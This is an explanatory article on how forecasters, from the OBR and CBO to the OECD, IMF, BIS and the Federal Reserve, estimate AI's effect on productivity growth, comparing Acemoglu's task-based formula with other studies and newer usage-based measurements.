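# How central banks and finance ministries forecast the productivity gains from AI, and how well such forecasts have done

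## What a productivity forecast contains and who makes one

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It does more than anything else to set living standards over the long run. Central banks, budget offices and finance ministries forecast it because interest rates, taxes and borrowing all depend on how much the economy can produce. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this harder. Many economists expect AI to become a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. But they disagree widely about how much it will add to output per hour, and when. Institutions that publish forecasts must still choose a figure. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official watchdog over the public finances, expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points (pp) a year to productivity growth by the medium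 term, about five years ahead, according to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

### The parts of the number

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so output growth is approximately growth in hours plus growth in labour productivity. If output rises by 2% in a year and hours rise by 0.5%, labour productivity has risen by about 1.5%.

Output per hour rises when workers have more capital, such as machines, buildings or software. A warehouse worker, for example, moves more parcels with a forklift than with a trolley. Economists call growth in capital per hour worked *capital deepening*. Output per hour also rises when a manager finds a better way to use the existing workers and forklifts. This gain counts as growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

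To separate the two, forecasters write output as a function of what goes into it. The OBR described the usual choice, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in *Forecasting potential output* (2022):

$$Y = A \cdot K^{\alpha} \cdot L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here Y is output, K the capital stock, L the hours worked and A the level of TFP. The exponent α is capital's share. Under the standard simplifying assumptions it equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. Dividing both sides by hours gives output per hour:

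$$\frac{Y}{L} = A \cdot \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In growth rates the product turns into a sum, the growth-accounting identity:

$$\text{growth in output per hour} = \text{capital's share} \times \text{growth in capital per hour} + \text{TFP growth}$$

Statisticians measure output and hours and estimate capital, but nobody measures A, or TFP. Analysts calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and hours from output growth, so the equation always balances, and any mistake about capital or hours ends up in TFP. Even a small mistake can change the split between capital and TFP. In the OBR's *Productivity growth international comparisons* (2018), forecast productivity growth of about 1% a year consists of 0.6 pp from capital and 0.4 pp from TFP if the capital stock wears out at 8% a year. At 9%, capital contributes 0.4 pp and TFP 0.6 pp.

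The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026) applies the identity to long-run growth. It divides capital into business and government capital, and gives hours a weight of two-thirds, government capital one-tenth, and business capital about 0.23. The OBR sets long-run TFP growth at 1.0% a year. Business capital adds about 0.4 pp and government capital between 0.1 and 0.2 pp, which brings growth in output per hour to about 1.5% a year.

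| Component | Weight | Growth per year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | – | 1.0% | 1.0 pp |
| Business capital per hour | 0.23 | about 1.5% | 0.35 pp |
| Government capital per hour | 0.10 | about 1.5% | 0.15 pp |
| Output per hour | | | 1.5% |

The capital growth rates in the table follow from the OBR's model, in which business capital settles at a fixed share of output and government investment stays at a roughly steady share of GDP. In the long run, capital per hour therefore grows as fast as output per hour. If both grow at rate g, the identity becomes g = 1.0 + ⅓g, so g = 1.5.

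Each extra 0.1 pp of TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by about 0.15 pp, because firms invest more as the economy gets richer. Some estimates of AI's effect refer to TFP and others to labour productivity, or output per hour, and comparing the two without converting them can make them seem to disagree when they don't. An estimate of 0.2 pp on TFP is equivalent to about 0.3 pp on labour productivity once capital has caught up.

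AI can enter the identity through capital, as data centres and software, and through TFP, as when staff use an AI system to find a better way to run a hospital's appointments. The model can't determine how large the TFP gain will be, and the OBR's 1.0% is an assumption. It is up from 0.8% in the medium term, partly because the OBR expects AI's effect to grow and partly because it expects the drag from Brexit to fade. The OBR gives no separate long-run figure for either.

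### What a tenth of a point is worth

Forecasts of productivity growth differ by tenths of a percentage point, and these differences compound. If hours worked don't change, an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year for ten years leaves output about 5.1% higher than it would otherwise be (1.005^10 ≈ 1.051).

| Extra growth per year | Output after 10 years | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
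| 0.1 pp | about 1% higher | about 5% higher |
| 0.5 pp | about 5% higher | about 28% higher |
| 1.5 pp | about 16% higher | more than double |

British GDP is a little over £3 trillion a year, so 5% of it is about £160 billion. The OBR's 0.2 pp for AI would come to about 2% over a full decade. The 1.5 pp in the bottom row, added to the OBR's long-run rate, makes 3% a year. That is high, but Britain's output per hour grew faster between 1946 and 1973, at 3.8% a year on the OBR's figures.

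When the gain arrives also matters. If the extra 0.5 pp starts only in the sixth year, output after ten years is about 2.5% higher, half as much as if it had started in the first year. Similarly, the OBR's average for the next 50 years is 1.4%, below its long-run rate of 1.5%, because growth starts at 1.0% and takes ten years to climb.

### Who forecasts, and for what

Central banks need an estimate of *potential output*, the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The *output gap* is the difference between actual and potential output. When actual output is above potential, firms compete for scarce workers and capacity, so wages and prices rise. When it is below, the economy has slack and inflation tends to fall. The OBR compares the growth of potential output to a "speed limit", because a central bank with an inflation target will raise interest rates if the economy grows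 faster than that for long.

Suppose GDP stands at 100. A central bank that puts potential output at 99 sees an economy running hot and leans towards higher rates. One that puts it at 101 sees slack. Both have the same GDP figures in front of them, and the disagreement is entirely about supply, which is where faster productivity growth from AI would show up. (AI may also move the neutral interest rate, the rate after inflation that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.)

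Observation can't settle that disagreement, because neither potential output nor the output gap can be observed or verified, even in hindsight, as the OBR acknowledges in *Potential output and the output gap*. OBR forecasters therefore start with measured GDP, estimate the gap using nine techniques, some purely statistical and some drawing on surveys of spare capacity and hiring difficulties, and infer potential output from the two. From that starting point, they project population, employment, average hours and output per hour separately. Because they generally assume that the Bank of England will close the gap, their forecast of GDP growth over five years depends mostly on growth in potential output, and the largest source of that is productivity.

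Budget offices care about the same quantity because governments tax wages, profits and consumer spending, all of which grow with GDP. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses its economic forecast mainly for ten-year budget projections and for analysing bills before Congress (Betz, *CBO’s Economic Forecast*, 2025). The OBR must by law report on whether the public finances are sustainable, and it estimates that a half-point change in annual productivity growth would move government borrowing by £40–50 billion a year by 2030–31.

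Budget offices also forecast under rules that a central bank doesn't face. The CBO assumes that current laws stay in force, including any changes already scheduled in them. For example, the limit on deducting state and local taxes was $40,000 in 2025 and drops to $10,000 after 2029, so the CBO's forecast includes that drop regardless of what Congress is expected to do.

Betz reported in July 2025 that the CBO set TFP growth by taking a weighted average of the previous 25 years and adding the effects of anything that departs significantly from those years. Because that period already includes smartphones, cloud computing and other innovations, the CBO would make a separate addition for AI only to the extent that its effect exceeds that of ordinary new technology. A forecaster who adds the whole of AI's gain to a historical average is assuming, probably unintentionally, that all other sources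 of innovation will contribute as much as before.

Many finance ministries write their own forecasts, though a government that plans to spend more has a reason to prefer a high growth figure. Britain has given this task to the OBR, created in 2010, whose three-member Budget Responsibility Committee is responsible for the forecast's judgements. Before the October 2026 Budget, the OBR sent the Treasury a forecast that excluded new policies. The Treasury replied with its measures, and the OBR estimated their effects on the economy and borrowing.

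The same arrangement applies to AI. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the British finance minister, assumed productivity gains from AI in her economic modelling. In the Treasury's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Reynolds (2025) gave no figure. She said the OBR was responsible for the outlook and had named AI as a possible source of faster growth, though the size and timing of the effect were uncertain.

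### Baselines, scenarios and the part that data can check

At the time of that reply, the Treasury could describe AI as an upside risk, a gain that might happen. By October 2026, the OBR had included a gain from AI of 0.2 percentage points a year in its central forecast, which the budget relies on.

An institution's *baseline* is the central projection on which it bases policy or a budget. The OBR describes its central forecast as the middle of a wide range, with outcomes well above and well below it about equally likely. It has to publish a single path because the government's main fiscal rule requires a surplus on day-to-day spending in a particular year, and the OBR must judge whether the government's plans meet that rule.

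A *scenario* is an alternative path under different assumptions, not necessarily the one its makers think most likely. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) contains one in which the recent weakness in productivity lasts for the whole forecast and another in which it is temporary and faster growth makes up the loss. The July 2026 pair uses past rates of TFP growth. The higher scenario has 1.3% a year, the rate in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and the lower has 0.2%, the rate from 2009 onwards according to the figures available when the scenarios were drawn up.

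A scenario shows what would follow from an assumption, so it makes little sense to mark it right or wrong. An institution can publish a scenario with very large gains from AI while its budget assumes only 0.2 pp. Institutions' labels don't always separate scenarios from baselines. The OBR calls the main path in its 50-year projections a "baseline scenario" and warns that these projections are not forecasts, because debt in almost all of them climbs until some future government would have to act. But the productivity assumption in that path is still the OBR's central judgement, so it belongs with the baselines.

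Baselines tend to change slowly. A month before the November 2025 Budget, Thwaites and Christensen (*Trend setters*, 2025) pointed out that the OBR had not significantly changed its view of trend productivity growth in eight years. The OBR cut its medium-term figure that November and set out its approach in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published at the same time.

A forecast of AI's contribution to productivity growth is harder to check than a forecast of total growth. The OBR's October 2026 forecast has trend output per hour growing by 1.1% in 2031, including 0.2 pp from AI. If the *outturn*, the figure that statisticians later measure, is exactly 1.1%, AI may have added 0.2 pp and everything else 0.9 pp, or AI may have added 0.5 pp while an energy shock and weak investment held the rest to 0.6 pp. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of how productivity would have grown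 without AI, which statistical offices don't measure.

So only the total forecast gets a direct test. The OBR compares its earlier forecasts with actual results every year, most recently in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). An accurate total is weak evidence that the AI component was right, since errors in the components can cancel out.

Even estimates of total productivity growth get revised after the fact. In September 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new estimate of hours worked. The old estimate relied on what people reported in a household survey, while the new one draws on more sources and assumes that workers take the holiday they are entitled to. Measured hours fell, output barely changed, and estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. *Revision of labour*, from the Resolution Foundation, a British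 think tank that studies living standards, puts growth in output per hour from 2007 to 2019 at twice the earlier estimate. Estimated growth in output per worker, the measure that matters for wages and tax revenue, rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year.

The revision is three times the size of the boost the OBR expects from AI. It also weakens the basis for the lower scenario of July 2026, which took its 0.2% for TFP from the old hours data. Fewer hours for the same output means that more of past growth came from TFP. *Real-time data*, the figures available when a forecaster has to decide, can differ this much from later revisions. The OBR had already closed its October forecast when the new numbers came out, and it put off any change to its productivity assumption until the next forecast.

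## How studies of single tasks become an economy-wide estimate

Forecasters usually estimate AI's contribution to productivity growth by taking trials that timed people doing a particular task with and without AI, such as answering a customer's complaint, and scaling the results up to the whole economy. Many do the scaling with a formula that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied to AI in 2024. Economists who chose different values for its four inputs have reached estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

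### Hulten's theorem

Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and a new tool cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 30%. The same bookkeeping now takes fewer people and machines, which frees resources worth 0.6% of GDP (2% × 30%). Those resources can produce something else, so TFP rises by about 0.6%.

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the same multiplication works for a whole economy. For each task, multiply its share of GDP by the proportional saving in its cost, then add up the results:

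$$\text{TFP growth} = \sum_{z} \chi_z \, \pi_z$$

Here χ is the share of GDP spent on task z, and π is the cost saving in that task. The theorem assumes small changes and competitive markets, in which the price of a task reflects its value. If bookkeeping gets cheaper, for example, firms will also buy more of it and move staff between jobs. In an efficient economy, these adjustments add almost nothing when the change is small, because the last worker to move produces about as much value in either job. After a large change, they can add a good deal, or the tasks that didn't get cheaper can limit the overall gain, so multiplying χ by π gives only an approximation.

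Nobody has a figure for the saving in every task, so forecasters work with averages:

$$\text{TFP gain over ten years} = \text{exposed share} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{labour cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

The first two terms give the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years, and the last two give the average cost saving in those tasks. The labour share is included because the trials measure savings in working time, and wages are only part of what a task costs.

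### Acemoglu's 0.66%

"Exposure" means working time that AI could save, whether or not anyone uses AI to save it. *The Jagged Global Economy*, a July 2026 paper on national differences, notes that critics dispute both how researchers add tasks up into occupations and how far theoretical exposure differs from actual use. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) based his first input on ratings from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, rate 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, by how much of each task AI could do. The ratings allowed for software that developers had yet to build on top of language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks made up 20% of all tasks.

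The exposure figure doesn't account for the cost of automation. Maja Svanberg and colleagues compared the price of computer-vision systems with the wages they would replace, and found that automation would save money in 23% of the exposed vision tasks. Acemoglu had no equivalent estimate for systems that handle text, so he applied the 23% to all exposed tasks, which he concedes is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying it by the 20% of tasks that are exposed gives 4.6% of all tasks.

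Acemoglu's 27% saving is the average of the results of two trials. In the first, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing jobs designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. In the second, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that agents given an AI assistant at one customer-service company resolved queries about 14% faster on average, though the best fifth of them gained nothing. Acemoglu left a third trial out of his main estimate, in which Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster. He considered that job too narrow, and too close to the assistant's training material, to represent other work.

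Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so a 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so TFP is 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Including the coding trial raises the total to 0.89%.

Some writers instead quote 0.71%, the figure in the April 2024 working paper, which used a labour share of 0.57. The published version uses a labour share of 0.535 and reports 0.66%.

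Acemoglu converts the TFP gain into a GDP gain by assuming that the capital stock grows in line with output. With a capital share of 0.43, he multiplies by 1.75, compared with 1.5 under the OBR's weights, and GDP rises by 1.16% over the decade. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, GDP rises by 1.56%, but the extra investment comes out of consumption, so the additional GDP doesn't make people better off.

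### The same formula with other inputs

In the same year, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 pp a year (*AI and Growth*, 2024). Changing Acemoglu's inputs to theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
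|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.99% |
| Share worth automating | 0.23 | 0.50 | 4.33% |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 6.42% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 6.84% |

The exposed share affects the estimate most and has the weakest support. The 0.60 comes from research on the abilities that jobs require, not the tasks that make them up, and Aghion and Bunel had to assume that it carries over to shares of GDP. The two task-based studies they cite estimate exposure at 18.5% and 19.9%. Replacing 0.60 with 0.20 and keeping their other inputs unchanged lowers the gain to 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 pp a year.

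Their argument about the share of tasks worth automating is stronger than Acemoglu's. The 23% is the share of vision tasks in which AI would have been cost-effective at the time, so keeping it fixed for ten years amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. They cite one estimate that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within a decade, and at 50% a year, about 80% would. Acemoglu objects that cheaper chips don't make programming or data cheaper, so the cost of a finished system falls more slowly. With a 10% annual decline, he gets a share of 30% and a TFP gain of about 0.9%.

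To estimate the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel restored the coding trial and used the later months of the customer-service trial, when the gain had grown from 14% to about 25%. Taking the lowest and then the highest value they considered plausible for every input, they got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom.

### The institutions' estimates

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, published their estimate in March 2023, a year before Acemoglu published his. They expected AI to add almost 1.5 pp a year to US labour productivity growth. The economist Tom Cunningham lists their assumptions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They judged that AI could do 13 of 39 kinds of work activity, up to a middling level of difficulty. A job with at least half its tasks exposed would probably be replaced, and one with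 10% to 49% exposed would become more productive. By that rule, AI would replace 7% of US jobs, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. Cunningham lists no deduction for tasks in which AI would cost more than it saves.

The ten-year period in the Goldman Sachs forecast begins only after AI is widely adopted. Briggs and Kodnani noted that past productivity booms started about 20 years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, so both forecasts could turn out right.

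Economists at the OECD, a research and policy body whose members are mostly rich countries, work industry by industry. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief (2024) assumed a 30% cost saving per task and combined it with each industry's exposure and an assumed pace of adoption. They then accounted for effects between industries. Cheaper legal or accounting services lower costs for every firm that buys them, which adds to the gain. The Baumol effect reduces the gain, because as AI makes some services cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on things it can't improve, such as haircuts and nursing care, and growth slows. For the United States, they estimated gains of 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year in TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 pp in labour productivity.

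A 2025 extension to the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 pp to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. Gains in several of the other countries were up to 50% smaller, because finance and information services make up less of those economies and firms may adopt AI more slowly. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and puts the TFP gain at up to 0.9 pp a year.

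International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe in 2025 and estimated a productivity gain of about 1% over five years. In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said AI could add 0.1 to 0.4 pp a year to productivity growth. According to the Lokmat Times, he told reporters that the IMF did not yet see such gains in economy-wide data. In January the IMF had said that AI could add up to 0.3 pp to global growth in 2026, as reported in Republic World's *IMF Flags Resilient 2026 Outlook Despite Trade Headwinds, Bets on AI Boom*. That figure is for GDP growth in a single year, which a data-centre building boom can raise before anyone becomes more productive.

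For its June 2026 outlook, the World Bank worked out what a range of published estimates would mean for global growth, rather than making its own. Its economists estimate that potential output grew by 3.6% a year in the 2000s and 2.8% in the 2010s, and will grow by about 2.2% a year this decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. In the optimistic scenario, AI lifts growth in the 2030s above the average of the 2000s, which would require adding roughly 1.4 percentage points a year to the present rate. Kenworthy, an economist at the Bank, and Papagianni put the mid-point of the early estimates at 0.6 percentage points, which would only return growth to its 2010s rate.

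In July 2026 Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, put the median of the published estimates at about 0.5 pp of TFP a year in their bulletin *AI and the global economy*. Its *Online annex* gives the median as 0.48 pp and lists the six studies used. Five are by economists already named here: Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, Briggs and Kodnani, and the OECD group (two studies). In the sixth, Antonin Bergeaud applies Acemoglu's method to the euro area and gets about 0.3 pp a year.

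The median of the six estimates is halfway between the middle two, which both come from the OECD group, so "the median across studies" is in practice the OECD's view. The six also aren't independent, since several share a formula and the same few trials. Two years earlier, BIS researchers had assumed a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year in a modelling exercise, relying partly on Goldman Sachs.

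The table sets the estimates side by side. Where a forecaster gave only an annual figure, the last column compounds it over ten years.

| Estimate | Economy | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain in level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | TFP | 0.07 pp | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu | US | GDP | 0.12 pp | 1.16% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Advanced economies | TFP | 0.68 pp | 6.8% |
| Briggs and Kodnani (Goldman Sachs) | US | Labour productivity | 1.5 pp, after wide adoption | about 15% |
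| OECD, 2024 | US | TFP | 0.25–0.6 pp | 3–6% |
| OECD, 2024 | US | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 pp | 4–9% |
| OECD, 2025 | US and UK | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 pp | 4–14% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | US | TFP | up to 0.9 pp | up to 9% |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | TFP | 0.3 pp | 3% |
| IMF staff, 2025 | Europe | TFP | 0.2 pp | 1% after five years |
| IMF chief economist, 2026 | Not stated | Productivity, kind not stated | 0.1–0.4 pp | 1–4% |
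| World Bank mid-point | World | Potential output | 0.6 pp, in the 2030s | 6% |
| BIS median | Mixed | TFP | 0.48 pp | 5% |

Some of the spread between estimates disappears when they all use the same measure of productivity. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 percentage points of total factor productivity is equivalent to about 1 percentage point of labour productivity once capital has adjusted, which is within the OECD's 2025 range. The gap between Acemoglu's estimate and all the others remains after this conversion.

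### What newer measurements do to the inputs

The trials behind these estimates used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to measure savings across far more kinds of work. It had Claude review 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each job would have taken a professional working alone, and how long it took with Claude's help. By Claude's estimates, the average job would have taken about 90 minutes unaided, and its help cut that time by about 80%, about three times Acemoglu's 27%.

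Tripling the labour-cost saving in Acemoglu's formula to 80%, with everything else unchanged, raises the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66% to about 2.0%, or 0.2 percentage points a year. The gain is still small because the saving applies to only 4.6% of tasks.

Anthropic's own total is much higher, at 1.8 pp a year for labour productivity and 1.1 pp for TFP if every US employer adopts current AI within ten years. This is partly because Acemoglu enters the time saving as a plain percentage, while Anthropic takes the logarithm of the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. The two methods give nearly the same result for small savings, but an 80% saving, which means working five times as fast, counts as 0.80 in Acemoglu's method and 1.61 in Anthropic's. Anthropic's labour productivity figure adds up to 18 points over the decade, or 0.18, and dividing that by 1.61 gives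 0.11. The estimate is therefore roughly what would follow if a ninth of all paid work in the United States went five times as fast and the rest didn't change. Acemoglu uses less than half that share of work and a sixth of the saving.

Taking logarithms is accurate only if workers can make up for a slow task by doing more of a fast one. Suppose a job is half writing and half meetings, and AI makes the writing five times as fast. If each report still needs as much meeting time as before, a day's work now takes 0.6 of a day and output per hour rises by 67%. The logarithmic method puts the rise at 124%, because it assumes the worker can replace some meetings with more reports. Economists call the ease of such swaps the elasticity of substitution, and the logarithmic method assumes it equals 1.

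Anthropic tested other values in January 2026 using a million conversations. The estimated gain falls from 1.8 pp a year to 0.7–0.9 pp at a value of 0.5, where slow tasks act as bottlenecks, and rises to 2.2–2.6 pp at 1.5. Acemoglu uses 0.5 when he models wages and investment, citing an estimate by Anders Humlum, and on that evidence the lower figures deserve more weight.

The January analysis also accounted for tasks that Claude fails to complete. Multiplying each saving by the success rate cuts the 1.8 pp estimate to 1.2 pp for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 pp for work that businesses send to the model through their own software. Allowing for bottlenecks as well lowers these figures to 0.8 and 0.6 pp. Success is less common on longer tasks. In the business data, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and 45% of those that would take over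 five hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. These rates describe models from 2025. Anthropic (2026) added in March that people who have used Claude for longer succeed more often and attempt more valuable work, so the rates would probably rise with experience even if the models stayed the same.

The threshold for counting a task as affected matters more than any of these choices. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, a threshold its researchers picked because it reproduced their earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times gives a gain of about 5 pp a year. That figure is not believable as a measure of current use, because AI has hardly taken over a task that appears so rarely. But the estimate clearly depends heavily on which tasks count as affected, the same input that contributed most to the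 gap between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's.

There are good reasons to think the 80% is too high. Claude estimated its own usefulness for the company that sells it, and the estimates leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its output. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software jobs with recorded durations, and they matched the actual ranking almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). That makes them useful for comparing tasks but is weak evidence that the average is right. Randomised trials, which compare people who have the tool with similar people who don't, have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases people took longer with AI.

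Employers may also never benefit from savings on a task. Research by Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, cited in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), used Danish administrative records and found that chatbot use had only small effects on earnings and hours. This evidence is indirect because earnings aren't output, but it is a reason not to use a trial result directly in a forecast.

### Hard tasks and slow firms

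Acemoglu argues that trials found large gains from AI because researchers picked easy tasks. He calls a task easy to learn if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and outcomes, as boiling an egg does. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder because the cause depends on the patient's history, many rare conditions could be responsible, and often nobody ever learns for certain what it was. An AI system has to learn such a task mainly by copying doctors, so it will tend to perform like an average doctor.

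Acemoglu's research assistant sorted part of the list of exposed tasks into easy and hard by hand, and a statistical model trained on that sample sorted the rest. About 73% of the exposed work, by wages, was classed as easy. Acemoglu kept the 27% labour saving for the easy tasks and assumed 7% for the hard ones, half the gain in the customer-service trial. This lowered his estimate of the TFP gain over ten years from 0.66% to 0.53%.

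The 7% is a guess, as he acknowledges, but it has little effect on the estimate. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would be 0.48%, and if it saved as much as on easy ones, the gain would return to 0.66%. The estimate is low because of the 4.6% share. A forecaster who thinks AI will perform well on hard tasks should start by raising that share.

Anthropic's data don't settle whether Acemoglu is right about hard tasks. The work people bring to Claude requires about 14.4 years of schooling on average, against 13.2 for all tasks in the economy, but Acemoglu separates tasks by how easily AI can learn them from examples, not by schooling. Writing a well-known piece of code, for instance, is difficult for most people but easy to learn from examples, because it is clear whether the code runs.

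Acemoglu's second point is that firms must spend time and money reorganising before they benefit from a new technology. Economists describe the result as a J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or dips while firms retrain staff and redesign their work, then rises. Acemoglu cites a prediction that the flat part lasts at least 20 years for digital technology, and notes that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. His 0.66% estimate leaves out both considerations, so he calls it an upper bound.

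Aghion and Bunel accept the delay but count it from a different year. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories had to be rebuilt around small motors. Aghion and Bunel date the present wave from the 1990s, when machine learning displaced hand-written rules, which would put the gains about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the 2050s. The analogy doesn't show which starting date is right, but it does suggest that the gains will vary from year to year, which a flat ten-year average hides. Economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, project AI's contribution year by year, with a peak of 0.2 pp in 2032 and a total of 1.5% by 2035.

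### What has no place in the formula

Hulten's theorem covers any small improvement in technology, but the four-input version counts only savings on tasks that people already do. Acemoglu lists two other ways AI could raise productivity but doesn't estimate either. One is that AI could keep improving tasks that machines have already taken over. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who have measured automation's contribution to US growth over the past 70 years, consider this the main source of the gain, because machines get better every year and the initial saving from switching to them is small by comparison (Jones and Tonetti). The formula counts only that initial saving.

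AI could also create new tasks and products. Acemoglu thinks these could be worth more than all the cost savings, though he doubts that AI research is heading that way. Some new products may also do harm. In one study, students would have paid to get everyone, themselves included, off TikTok and Instagram. Acemoglu uses it to sketch a case in which manipulative uses of AI raise GDP by 2% but leave people 0.72% worse off, a loss that a forecast of GDP alone would miss.

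An alternative to the task list is to start from what firms invest. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, extrapolates from recent investment in software, data and research and from how much these have contributed to growth. His central estimate is up to 1 pp a year of labour productivity in the United States and about 0.3 pp in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him. The US figure is close to the upper half of the OECD's range for the country. Haskel's method uses no exposure ratings, but it assumes that AI will follow the path of earlier software.

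Faster research is the largest effect these estimates leave out. Savings on existing tasks raise the level of output, but growth returns to its old rate once every firm has adopted the technology. If AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, growth could stay higher. Acemoglu left this out in 2024 because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also left it out, so they called their estimate of 0.68 percentage points a possible lower bound.

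Economists who model the research process disagree about how much bottlenecks matter, and *Bridging Distant Ideas*, an April 2026 paper on AI in research, reviews the debate. Jones argues that the steps AI can't speed up, such as physical experiments, will limit the rest. Other economists have built a model in which growth accelerates without limit despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads through research quickly enough. In 2023, Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek multiplied a 30% gain for office and professional workers by a 60% share of the economy to get 18% over ten years. They then assumed that faster innovation would add 1 percentage point a year to growth indefinitely. On that path, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of a third in the CBO projection they started from.

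## What central banks assume about AI and productivity

Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of Canada estimate AI's contribution to annual growth in total factor productivity at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. That is below the half a point that the Bank for International Settlements found in the middle of the published estimates. The Bank of Canada includes its figures in its baseline forecast, while the ECB presents its own as scenarios. The US Federal Reserve allows for AI in its forecasts but publishes no number for it, so outsiders have to rely on its minutes, its officials' speeches and one projection of long-run growth.

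### The Federal Reserve

Four times a year, officials on the Fed's rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), submit projections of GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the Fed's own interest rate, but not productivity. The projections cover the current year, the next two years and the "longer run", and the Fed publishes the medians. The June 2026 medians leave out the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, who submitted no projections, according to the FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026).

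For each meeting, the Fed's staff write a much more detailed forecast that covers productivity and potential output. The Fed releases it only after about five years, so the staff's 2026 assumption about AI will become public in about 2032.

Until then, the best public clue is officials' median projection for longer-run growth. This is the rate they expect once temporary shocks have passed, and so their estimate of how fast potential output will grow. The median rose in March 2026 and did not change in June.

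| Median projection of GDP growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| March 2026 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The December and March figures come from *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* by Newsquawk, a financial news service, and the June figures from Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor*. Newsquawk also reports that analysts had expected no change for the longer run. In September the medians for 2026 to 2028 were 2.3%, 2.4% and 2.2%, according to *美联储FOMC经济预期* by the Chinese newspaper Securities Times.

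The committee publishes its medians without reasons, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the 0.2-point rise reflects AI. A median of 2.0% is not high by the committee's own standards, since it was the same throughout the second half of 2015 and the first half of 2016 (FRED, *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*, 2025), before officials were thinking about language models.

Calculating productivity growth from GDP growth also requires a forecast of growth in hours worked, which the officials don't publish either. If an official raised longer-run GDP growth from 1.8% to 2.0% and cut expected growth in hours from 0.5% to 0.3% because fewer immigrants were arriving, the implied productivity growth would rise by 0.4 points, twice the change in the table. US net immigration fell from 1.9 million people in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025, so the implied increase in productivity growth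 may well be larger than 0.2 points.

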